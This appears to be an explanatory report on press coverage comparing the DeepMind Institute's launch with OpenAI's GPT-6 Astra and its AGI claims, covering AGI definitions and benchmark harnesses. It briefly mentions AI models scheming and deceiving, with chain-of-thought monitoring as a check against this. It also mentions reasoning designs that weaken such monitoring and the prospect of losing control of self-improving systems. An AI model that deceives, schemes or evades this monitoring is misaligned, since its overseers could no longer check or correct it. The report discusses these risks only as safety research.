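# How the press compared the DeepMind Institute with OpenAI on AGI

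## What is the DeepMind Institute, and why was it compared with OpenAI?

The DeepMind Institute is an online platform for essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its consequences for society. Researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, launched it on 16 September 2026. Thirteen days earlier, their competitor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spoken of "the AGI era". Some news reports of the institute's launch, in several languages, contrasted the two laboratories.

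Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with general human-level ability, unlike a program that does one job well. The institute's directors define it by the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, while OpenAI defines it by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### A platform inside Google

The institute has three directors, all senior figures at Google. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, lists their posts. Shane Legg, the institute's managing editor, co-founded DeepMind and is its Chief AGI Scientist. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, chairs the lab and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He was still the lab's chief executive in July, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) gives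 him that title. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, a report for the news site Axios, describes the DeepMind Institute as a forum where researchers at Google, DeepMind and elsewhere can address the biggest questions about AGI's effects on society in writing that the public can follow. In their introductory essay, the directors say they created it because society needs "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" to reach a consensus on what to do. They expect contributors to disagree, and to change their minds as evidence comes in. Manyika told Curi in an interview that he does not see how safety can work country by country when everybody will use the technology. Legg made a similar point about science, saying that a breakthrough in China or Japan advances the same frontier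 as one in the United States.

A disclaimer at the bottom of the DeepMind Institute's home page describes the pieces as "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' own ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view".

The DeepMind Institute is part of Google DeepMind rather than an independent body, and it is smaller than the word "institute" may suggest. People at Google started it, direct it and wrote most of what it published at launch. On launch day its home page listed essays and their authors, but no research staff, board or budget. The page sat on DeepMind's own web domain, under a slogan promising bold thinking "from the lab that pioneered the field". The research behind the essays comes at least partly from ordinary DeepMind teams. Alex Imas, the lab's director of AGI economics, writes on Substack that he joined Google DeepMind to develop a research programme on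 the subject, and he has published his group's first project through the institute. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*, on the French site Developpez.com, correctly places the institute within the company but calls it a think tank, when "publishing platform" is probably more accurate.

How much weight the disclaimer deserves depends on who is writing. Hassabis, Legg and Manyika say of the basic tasks that today's systems still fail at, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon." A reader can fairly take this as the view of people who lead Google's AI research, but it is not a company position, and the press did not always separate the two. Constantin's article quotes the disclaimer, yet its summary line reads "AGI is close, Google DeepMind says." For OpenAI, the press drew on a product release and a remark by the company's president, so it was partly comparing signed essays with corporate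 announcements.

### What the institute published

The institute opened with five pieces, an introduction and four essays:

- Legg, Manyika and Hassabis, in *Introducing the DeepMind Institute*, argue that AGI is near and that understanding its consequences will take work from many disciplines.
- Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, safety researchers at DeepMind, make *The case for reasoning transparency*. People can check a model for scheming and deception by reading its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes while working towards an answer, and Shah and Dragan want developers to keep that possible.
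- Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies that societies could adopt to manage economic disruption from AI.
- Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, asks what kind of society people should want AGI to bring about.
- Hassabis, in *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, proposes a way of testing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

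Much of the reporting on the launch draws on the introduction. Its three authors concede that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*. Constantin reports that they name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and add "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". The directors' claim that AGI is close therefore comes with an admission that it is not here yet.

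Cave is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, and the only one of the eight launch authors whom the site lists without a post at Google or DeepMind. In his essay, he argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough. If AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which changes they want, and for that they need some picture of a good outcome. Cave draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century and arrives at what he calls a pragmatic utopianism, one of humility as well as hope, in which AGI would help establish the conditions for human flourishing. He takes no position on whether AGI has arrived or how any particular lab should build its models, and the essay gives little support to a story about two companies at odds.

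Six more essays had appeared by 29 October. *The case for global benefit from AI* seems to have come first, which may explain why Curi listed "global access" among the launch topics although the home page had no essay on it that day. On 24 September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as a society of AI agents that can do together what no single model can. *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*, *Bending the Curve of Discovery*, which is about AI in science, and *What is work for?* followed. On 29 October, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) returned to economics with *The Economics of Intelligence*, which links economic transformation to how well AI agents coordinate as well as to their individual skills. By then, each of the three directors was a named author of at least one essay besides the introduction.

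### What came before Astra

Hassabis's essay proposing a framework was not a response to OpenAI's release, because he neither wrote nor revised it afterwards. According to the DeepMind Institute's home page, the essay first appeared on X, and the press covered it on 14 July, seven weeks before Astra. That day, Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, described a plan for a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed, much as FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation, oversees brokers on Wall Street. The proposal had been public for two months when the institute offered it in September.

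The economics essay is nearly as clear a case. Its web page's metadata gives a publication date of 9 July, eight weeks before Astra and almost ten before the institute opened. The institute was not yet public in July, so this is probably the date someone first created the page. The metadata also shows a change on 17 September, the day after the institute opened, so some sentences may be newer. But Jacobs and Imas can hardly have conceived a comparison of eleven policies in response to a model that OpenAI had not yet released. If the July date is right, planning for the institute was probably also under way before Astra.

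The corresponding date for Cave's essay is 4 September, one day after Astra. Cave probably didn't write it in response, because a day would have been very little time to produce a scholarly essay with references and footnotes, and its subject is far from any model release.

The remaining two pieces, the introduction and the essay on reasoning transparency, came out with the launch, so they could have been revised with Astra in view. The timing alone doesn't show whether they were.

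The transparency essay was published during an argument about OpenAI. *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report of the launch, summarises Shah and Dragan's worry that new model designs make monitoring harder. That passage links to a TechCrunch story of 2 September about safety experts' alarm at a new OpenAI reasoning technique. The events in the weeks around the launch were as follows.

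| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 September | TechCrunch, a technology news site, reports safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's new reasoning technique |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the industry must slow down |
| By 16 September | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI has arrived |
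| 16 September | The DeepMind Institute launches |

The institute's launch-day home page does not mention OpenAI. Legg's comments to the Financial Times gave reporters a better basis for a contrast. According to Constantin, Legg thought it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, and he found Amodei's call to slow releases "worth considering". The first remark was easy to read as a rebuttal, whether or not Legg meant it as one, because it came less than two weeks after Astra and Brockman and Huang were already on record.

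## Which news reports drew the comparison, and where did they get it?

The contrast between DeepMind and OpenAI came mainly from one interview Shane Legg gave the Financial Times around the time of the launch. News sites that retold the interview contrasted Legg with OpenAI's president. Another group of reports, probably based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes the institute's proposals without naming OpenAI in their text. At Axios, Curi had her own remarks from Legg and James Manyika and did not mention OpenAI either.

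The fullest retellings of the interview are in Chinese. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) headlined its report *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a warning that AI's capabilities must not run ahead of safety. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS used almost the same headline, *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*, but added a call for caution about AGI. Constantin used the interview in her English-language report for The Next Web.

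The Ukrainian report by Сизов (Sizov) for the site InternetUA and 24matins' French report, *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026), follow TechCrunch. The Russian technology site 3DNews probably does too. It is harder to trace the sources of the French article on Developpez.com and Webrazzi's Turkish report, *Google DeepMind, yapay genel zekanın (AGI) toplumsal etkilerine odaklanan bir enstitü kurdu* (2026). The Greek site Techgear promised its readers an account of a disagreement with OpenAI. Gigazine covered the launch in Japanese, but its angle and source are unclear.

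In the table, a plain "no" means that the whole article leaves OpenAI out. A dash marks a detail that is not established.

| Outlet | Language | Date in 2026 | Is OpenAI named? | Contrast drawn | Source relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | English | By 16 September | Yes, judging by the Chinese retellings | Legg doubts that Astra is AGI | Its interview with Legg |
| Axios (Curi) | English | 16 September | No | None | The institute's announcement; remarks by Manyika and Legg |
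| The Next Web (Constantin) | English | 16 September | Not in the headline or summary | Legg against declarations that AGI is here | Financial Times; the institute's introduction |
| Phoenix | Chinese | 17 September | Yes | Legg against Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang; an essay against Astra | Financial Times |
| TVBS | Chinese | 17 September | Yes | Legg against Huang and OpenAI's leadership; an essay against Astra | Financial Times |
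| TechCrunch | English | Probably 17 to 19 September | Probably only through a link | Probably none | Probably the institute's essays |
| Developpez.com | French | By 18 September | Not in the headline or summary | None in the headline or summary | The institute's introduction, at least in part |
| Webrazzi | Turkish | 18 September | Not in the headline or subheading | None in the headline or subheading | — |
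| InternetUA (Сизов) | Ukrainian | 19 September | Only in a link's address | None | Probably TechCrunch, uncredited |
| 24matins | French | 20 September | No | None | Probably TechCrunch, uncredited |
| 3DNews | Russian | — | — | Dwells on the essays' proposals | Probably TechCrunch |
| Techgear | Greek | — | Yes, in the page description | The institute against "uncontrolled" AGI development and against OpenAI | — |

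This coverage mentions Anthropic more often than OpenAI. Constantin, Phoenix, TVBS, Сизов and 24matins all report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. A reader who followed only these reports might well have thought the news was about Amodei's proposal, with OpenAI as a side issue.

### How the Financial Times interview travelled

Constantin and TVBS link to the same Financial Times article, and Phoenix credits the newspaper in its first sentence. Constantin's report went online at 17:19 UTC on 16 September, so the Financial Times must have published its article by then. Phoenix followed about seven hours later, and TVBS about seven hours after Phoenix.

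The details match too. Constantin quotes Legg calling Amodei's proposal "worth considering", and Phoenix has the same words in Chinese. Both add that Amodei wanted to slow releases of frontier models without a complete pause. Phoenix and TVBS also share three details that Curi's article lacks:

- Legg still gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", his term for an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can, by 2028.
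- Manyika says that the race Google wants to be in is the race to get the technology right.
- Legg doubts that Astra meets even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

Legg's doubt about Astra turned the launch into a story about two labs. He measured OpenAI's model against OpenAI's standard, so he was disagreeing with that company rather than making a general remark that it is too early to declare AGI. He said this in an interview, and the institute's home page has nothing comparable.

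Brockman's side of the contrast also came from an interview. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, which has its own AGI conference and journal, cites a conversation with the technology newsletter Stratechery for his remarks. Brockman said that people may one day look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang was the one who said outright that "AGI has arrived."

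The retellings blurred this difference. Phoenix's opening paragraph attributes the quotation "AGI has arrived" to both men, although the article later gives Brockman's phrase about the AGI era separately. TVBS attributes the claim to Huang and senior figures at OpenAI, without naming Brockman. Readers in Taiwan therefore saw a view that Brockman had marked as personal presented as something close to the company's position. Legg's answer went through a similar change, because headlines identified him as DeepMind's co-founder and the articles combined his remarks with the institute's launch. The resulting picture of a dispute between the two labs rests largely on what two executives told journalists.

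Phoenix and TVBS draw a second contrast, about Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan's essay on reasoning transparency. According to Phoenix, the essay criticizes how quickly Astra was released, and Shah and Dragan see a "worrying" decline in the transparency of its reasoning. TVBS also mentions a worrying decline but ties it to OpenAI's decision to release Astra quickly, which makes little sense. Most likely, both writers worked from the same Financial Times passage, which mentioned the release, the model and the decline close together, and TVBS compressed it too far.

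Сизов and 24matins summarise the same essay at some length, but neither mentions Astra. In their versions, Shah and Dragan write about new model designs in general and ask developers and regulators to face the trade-off with safety. Criticism of a competitor's new product would be an obvious thing to report, so its absence from both summaries is a reason to be cautious about Phoenix's claim that the essay targets Astra. The claim could still be true, because journalists reading the same essay can pick out different passages.

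TVBS may also have mixed in a second source. Its article ends with Legg saying that AI is a global technology and that no country can handle its safety alone. Phoenix has no such remark, but Curi quotes Manyika in Axios saying something very similar. Either Legg made the same point to the Financial Times, or TVBS took the remark from Axios and misattributed it to Legg. A misattribution would not affect the contrast with OpenAI, but it would show that an article linking to the Financial Times can include material from elsewhere.

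### How the TechCrunch report travelled

Сизов does not credit TechCrunch but appears to have used it as a source. The photograph at the top of his page loads from TechCrunch's server, and three of the five links in the text lead to TechCrunch stories, dated 2, 12 and 17 September. The other two lead to the institute's essays.

Сизов's links show that he had read TechCrunch, and errors in the Ukrainian suggest that he, or a translation program, was also working from an English text. In his last sentence, Amodei calls on the industry to "speed up" the development of frontier AI, the opposite of what Amodei wanted. The TechCrunch story linked there is about a plan to "pace the frontier", and misreading "pace" as "quicken" would produce this mistake. Сизов also calls Manyika *виконавчий директор*, which readers would normally take to mean chief executive of Google. The phrase "Google executive"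 in an English original would explain that error.

24matins names no source, but its article closely resembles the Ukrainian one. Both say that the institute wants to highlight differences of view between Google, Google DeepMind and the wider research community. Both count four essays but describe only two, first Shah and Dragan's and then Demis Hassabis's. The clearest match is a sentence about the wider debate, which says that the shift towards concrete proposals "accelerated this week" as industry leaders backed elements of Amodei's call. It appears at the end of Сизов's article and near the beginning of the 24matins one.

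The French article has neither of the Ukrainian article's errors. It correctly describes Amodei as calling for a slowdown and Manyika as a *dirigeant*, an executive, so 24matins probably did not work from InternetUA. A common English source explains both the shared sentences and the different mistakes, and TechCrunch is the best candidate because of the links and the photograph. The evidence for 3DNews is weaker, because although its article also dwells on the essays' proposals, any journalist who had read the essays might do the same.

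The links also help date the missing original. Сизов's text refers to a TechCrunch story of 17 September and went online on the morning of 19 September, so the version it drew on must have appeared between those dates. By then the Financial Times interview had been public for at least several hours. TechCrunch's reporter could have used Legg's comment about Astra but, judging by the two retellings, did not.

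The Ukrainian article's link to TechCrunch's story of 2 September still has "OpenAI" in its address. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a post on a technology discussion site, quotes the beginning of that story, which describes Astra's use of "recurrent depth", a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text. TechCrunch credited The Information, a technology news site that had reported the technique on 1 September.

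DeepMind was therefore not the first to worry about how Astra reasons. The link, which TechCrunch's reporter probably chose, suggests a connection between the essay and OpenAI without stating it. Phoenix and TVBS state outright that Shah and Dragan criticised Astra. 24matins dropped the link, so its readers would have had no reason to think of OpenAI.

### Why some reports counted three essays and others four

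Phoenix writes that the DeepMind Institute opened with three essays, on AI safety, economic policy and a "new utopianism", while Сизов and 24matins count four. Phoenix, and probably the Financial Times before it, seems to have left out Hassabis's essay, which the institute reprinted from X. Both counts are defensible, and the difference is another sign that the two groups of reports had different sources. Curi also names four subjects, but she includes global access to AI and omits Hassabis's framework.

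How the reports treated Hassabis's essay matters more than the number. His plan was already two months old. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) had presented it in July as an exclusive and a "personal manifesto". Сизов and 24matins describe the plan as part of the institute's first collection, alongside Amodei's call and the events of "this week", and neither gives the July date. Hassabis's proposal, including the slowdown, came before Amodei's call, but their readers could easily conclude that he was joining a debate Amodei had started a few days earlier.

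The TechCrunch group's reports don't exaggerate the quarrel with OpenAI, and they describe the proposals more fully, but they make the essays look more like a response to September's news than they were. The Financial Times group happens to avoid that problem because it leaves the framework out of its count.

### Techgear's version and the institute's status

Techgear went further with the comparison than the other outlets. Its headline sets the institute against "uncontrolled" AGI development, and in its page description, the short text that search engines can show under a headline, Techgear tells readers to expect a disagreement with OpenAI. Phoenix also used its page description to highlight Legg's view that current models fall short of OpenAI's definition of AGI, but its headline is about safety in general, and its first sentence attributes the remarks to an interview.

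The institute is a platform whose directors hold senior posts at a company that is itself building AGI, so the word "uncontrolled" describes its purpose poorly. The word implies that somebody else is developing AGI recklessly and that the institute exists to oppose them. Legg did warn that capabilities must not advance faster than safety, and the institute has published proposals for testing models and keeping their reasoning readable, but this does not make it a campaign against OpenAI.

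Techgear also calls the institute independent, which is the most serious error in the coverage. The institute is part of Google DeepMind. Readers who think it is independent will take Shah and Dragan's essay, or Legg's opinion of Astra, as an outside judgement, when both come from employees of one of OpenAI's main competitors. They may still be right, but readers should know about the commercial interest. The mistake is understandable because "institute" sounds academic and the disclaimer separates the essays from Google's official view.

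Other reports got the status right, including *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*. According to Webrazzi's subheading, the institute will bring together experts from the company and the global research community.

Techgear's source for the contrast is uncertain. Its mention of a disagreement with OpenAI suggests the Financial Times interview or a retelling of it. But Techgear also mentions universal basic capital (an ownership stake in productive assets for everyone), which neither Phoenix nor TVBS does. Constantin's summary line refers to "giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth", so The Next Web could be the source of both. Techgear's writer could equally have read the economics essay and taken the comparison with OpenAI from elsewhere.

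The remaining outlets covered other aspects of the launch. The Developpez.com headline quotes Hassabis on a "non-zero probability of disaster", and the summary presents the institute as a new platform for his campaign to prepare society for AGI. 24matins focuses mostly on how practical the debate has become, and its writer says Hassabis's plan already reads like an instruction manual.

Curi's article differs most from Techgear's. She places the launch among growing calls for countries, including the United States and China, to work together on AI. Legg and Manyika spoke to her about a shared technology and a worldwide scientific community, while the Financial Times reported Legg's doubts about Astra. The two newsrooms published on the same day and had spoken to the same people, so much of the difference probably comes from what each reporter asked and chose to use.

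## Has AGI arrived, and by whose definition?

Greg Brockman thinks OpenAI has reached AGI, and Shane Legg thinks it is too early for anyone to say so. Their views are closer than the headlines suggested, because both men hedged and they mean different things by AGI. But Legg also said Astra falls short of OpenAI's own definition, which is a claim about what the model can do. OpenAI's published test results are not enough to settle whether he is right.

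### What Brockman said

Brockman discussed AGI twice around the launch. He was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the release and published the day after it. He said that AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing" and that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." He also said that "in some ways" we are in the AGI era now, and that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He did not say which.

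Brockman's own criterion in that interview was loose. It was whether a system behaves as people would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. His interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman treated this as an engineering detail and was content for a model to write its memories in a scratchpad.

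At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman went further, saying he personally thinks "we're there". The AGI Society attributes that remark to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript does not contain it, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* prints it next to a line that other reporters heard at the briefing. The correction matters a little because a view Brockman offered at OpenAI's own launch event carries more of the company's authority than one from a newsletter interview.

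Brockman still hedged about whether AGI had arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing by The New Stack, a technology news site. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the ..."

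Kahn (2026) explains in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI made it the preferred partner for selling any model short of AGI, so a declaration of AGI could have ended that status. The Information reported that a 2023 version of the companies' agreement defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Without such a clause, OpenAI's president can say "we're there" at little commercial risk.

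Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### How a personal view became a company claim

Reporters were inconsistent about including Brockman's qualifications, sometimes within one article. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, wrote that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies, but the headline attributes his closing line to the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) opens with an unqualified claim and later quotes Brockman as saying "I do leave it up to the reader to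 decide for themselves".

Franzen (2026) wrote in VentureBeat's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that "the company says" Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. The aggregator Kagi News (2026) omitted "likely" in its summary, reporting that OpenAI said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, and then gave the economic definition from OpenAI's charter. A reader would conclude that OpenAI had assessed Astra against that definition and announced that Astra met it.

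OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not say that AGI has arrived. It calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and uses the term AGI only in the names of benchmarks. Bauschard (2026) noticed this the next day in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a commentary on AI and education. He reads Brockman as making a historical claim about how people will one day see this period, not reporting that Astra passed a test.

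That is a fair reading of "the AGI era", but it doesn't cover "I do think we're there", which is about the present. The reporters also had some excuse, because when a company's president ends an official briefing with a slogan, headline writers will probably attribute it to the company.

### Huang's claim and his interest in it

On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra's training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. An earlier post, which he deleted, had said 300,000, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

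Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does, since Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion. The research firm Forrester agrees with Huang's conclusion, but its article *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions".

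Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, and his record is another. By Fortune's count, he had declared AGI twice before. One of those times was in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him an unusual definition of AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI", then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. Later in the conversation, Kahn reports, he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. His March claim is also inconsistent with the claim that Astra brought AGI in September.

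Brockman and Legg have interests of their own. Brockman was launching a product, and Legg works for a competitor.

### Legg's answer

In Phoenix's account of the Financial Times interview, Legg qualified his doubt about Astra. He granted that these models can do impressive things and that organisations define AGI differently. He said it was unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's standard, though he thought it did not.

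Phoenix loosely paraphrases OpenAI's definition as the ability to complete most economically valuable cognitive labour. OpenAI's charter is more demanding, since it requires systems to outperform people and doesn't limit the work to cognitive labour. Legg, the Financial Times or the Chinese writer may have simplified the definition. The simplification doesn't help Astra, because a model that failed the easier version would almost certainly fail the charter's.

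Legg also repeated his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He had made it well before Astra, in a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry that Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) dates to 11 December 2025, so he did not choose the date to play down a competitor's release. But he kept the same number after nine months of rapid progress, which could mean that the progress matched his expectations or that he had not revisited them.

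On timing alone, the forecast is close to Brockman's position, and the two men could be less than two years apart. A 50% chance of AGI by 2028 is compatible with its arrival in 2026 or 2027, and Brockman allowed that the decisive model might be the one after Astra.

### What the definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Three parts of this definition need interpreting before anyone can apply it. "Highly autonomous" seems to exclude a tool that a person has to steer. "Outperform" requires a comparison with people doing the same work. "Most" requires some way of adding up all the work in an economy, and the definition leaves open whether physical jobs count. If they do, it is much harder to argue that a model that operates only a computer qualifies.

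Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, described a further problem to Information Age. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. An unchanged model could therefore cross the threshold, or drop back below it, because the labour market changed. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson finds no easier to measure because it doesn't specify which humans, or what the AI must be smarter at.

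The DeepMind Institute's definition of AGI requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and has no economic criterion. A system could do most office work at a profit and still not qualify if it lacked a mental ability that few employers pay for.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises the scale Legg described in the Fry interview. It starts with minimal AGI, which only has to match what most people can typically do and is the subject of his 2028 forecast. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg expected minimal AGI in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years later.

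Taken literally, the institute's definition is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, since some human brains produce theories and symphonies. The 2028 forecast is therefore for an easier target than the one the institute defines. Phoenix reports the definition and the forecast a paragraph apart without noting the difference, so a reader could easily assume both refer to the same kind of AGI.

Legg has also proposed a test for whether a system has reached AGI. The system first has to pass a broad set of tasks that people can typically do. Teams of people then get months, with access to every detail of the system, to look for a typical human task that it fails. If they find none, it passes. The search matters because developers can train a model for a fixed set of tasks more easily than for whatever a hostile team may think of. A pass would be more convincing the harder the teams had looked.

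### DeepMind's framework for measuring progress

Kahn raised an obvious question about Legg's wording: which cognitive things, and which people? *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper that Legg and other DeepMind researchers published in March 2026, gives a partial answer, and Kahn's article describes its method.

The researchers divide intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. They propose giving the same tests of each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, the system has to match or beat the median adult on all ten.

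Because every condition has to hold, the weakest faculty decides the result. A model that beats 99% of adults in nine faculties but only 40% of them in long-term memory would not be AGI, despite its high average. The researchers chose this rule with today's models in mind. They call the models' abilities "jagged" because the models are far ahead of most people in mathematics and factual recall, but well behind average people at learning from experience, remembering over long periods and understanding social situations.

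A framework from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others also uses ten domains, but combines the results into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. A single score makes progress easy to follow but can hide a serious gap in one domain.

DeepMind's March framework measures AI against the median adult, an ordinary person, so its bar is near minimal AGI. Nobody could have applied the framework in full that month, since the researchers were offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where existing tests were weakest.

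### Why Astra has two scores on one test

Astra's most often cited result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

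The set-ups differ in their harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and keeps. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach five weeks before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, an earlier model,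 GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while producing a sixth as much output.

With Astra, memory mattered more than how hard the model thought. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
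| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. People remember their recent thinking as they play the games, and Astra retains its own in OpenAI's products, so the score with the adapter better reflects what customers will get. ARC Prize wants the standard harness so that it can compare companies' models on equal terms. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which is reasonable, since a person with a notepad and a poor memory could probably learn to take better notes.

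OpenAI's results table mixes scores from two harnesses. It puts Astra's 99.9%, which a footnote says came from OpenAI's own harness, beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an enormous jump, and admits that the site's own launch coverage used the wrong pair.

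Franzen reported a score of 98.6% for Astra, using material OpenAI sent out in advance, but the published score is 99.9%. The figures probably differ because, in ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the best score at any effort.

In August, before Astra, Nvidia reported 100% on the 25 public games using its own harness. The Next Web says the harness ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% without it. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from a different, semi-private set of games, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to treat a near-perfect score as the moment AGI arrived.

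Astra's efficiency is more impressive than the headline score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but says Astra has passed human parity by this measure.

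It nevertheless writes of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. When ARC Prize launched them, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### What each definition would conclude about Astra

The AGI Society attempted a wider comparison on 10 September. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It then compared Astra's published results with proposed tests dating back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For that test, and for one of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't account for, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the other tests.

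The society also distinguished Astra's achievements from those of OpenAI as a whole. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, produced the proposed proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. The work is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, and only indirect evidence about Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were discussing.

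Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people, but OpenAI's table compares Astra only with other AI models. On AutomationBench, one of the tests that OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%. Without a human score on the same tasks, this result doesn't show whether Astra meets the definition. Astra would be ahead of skilled people if they scored 30%, but far behind if they scored 90%.

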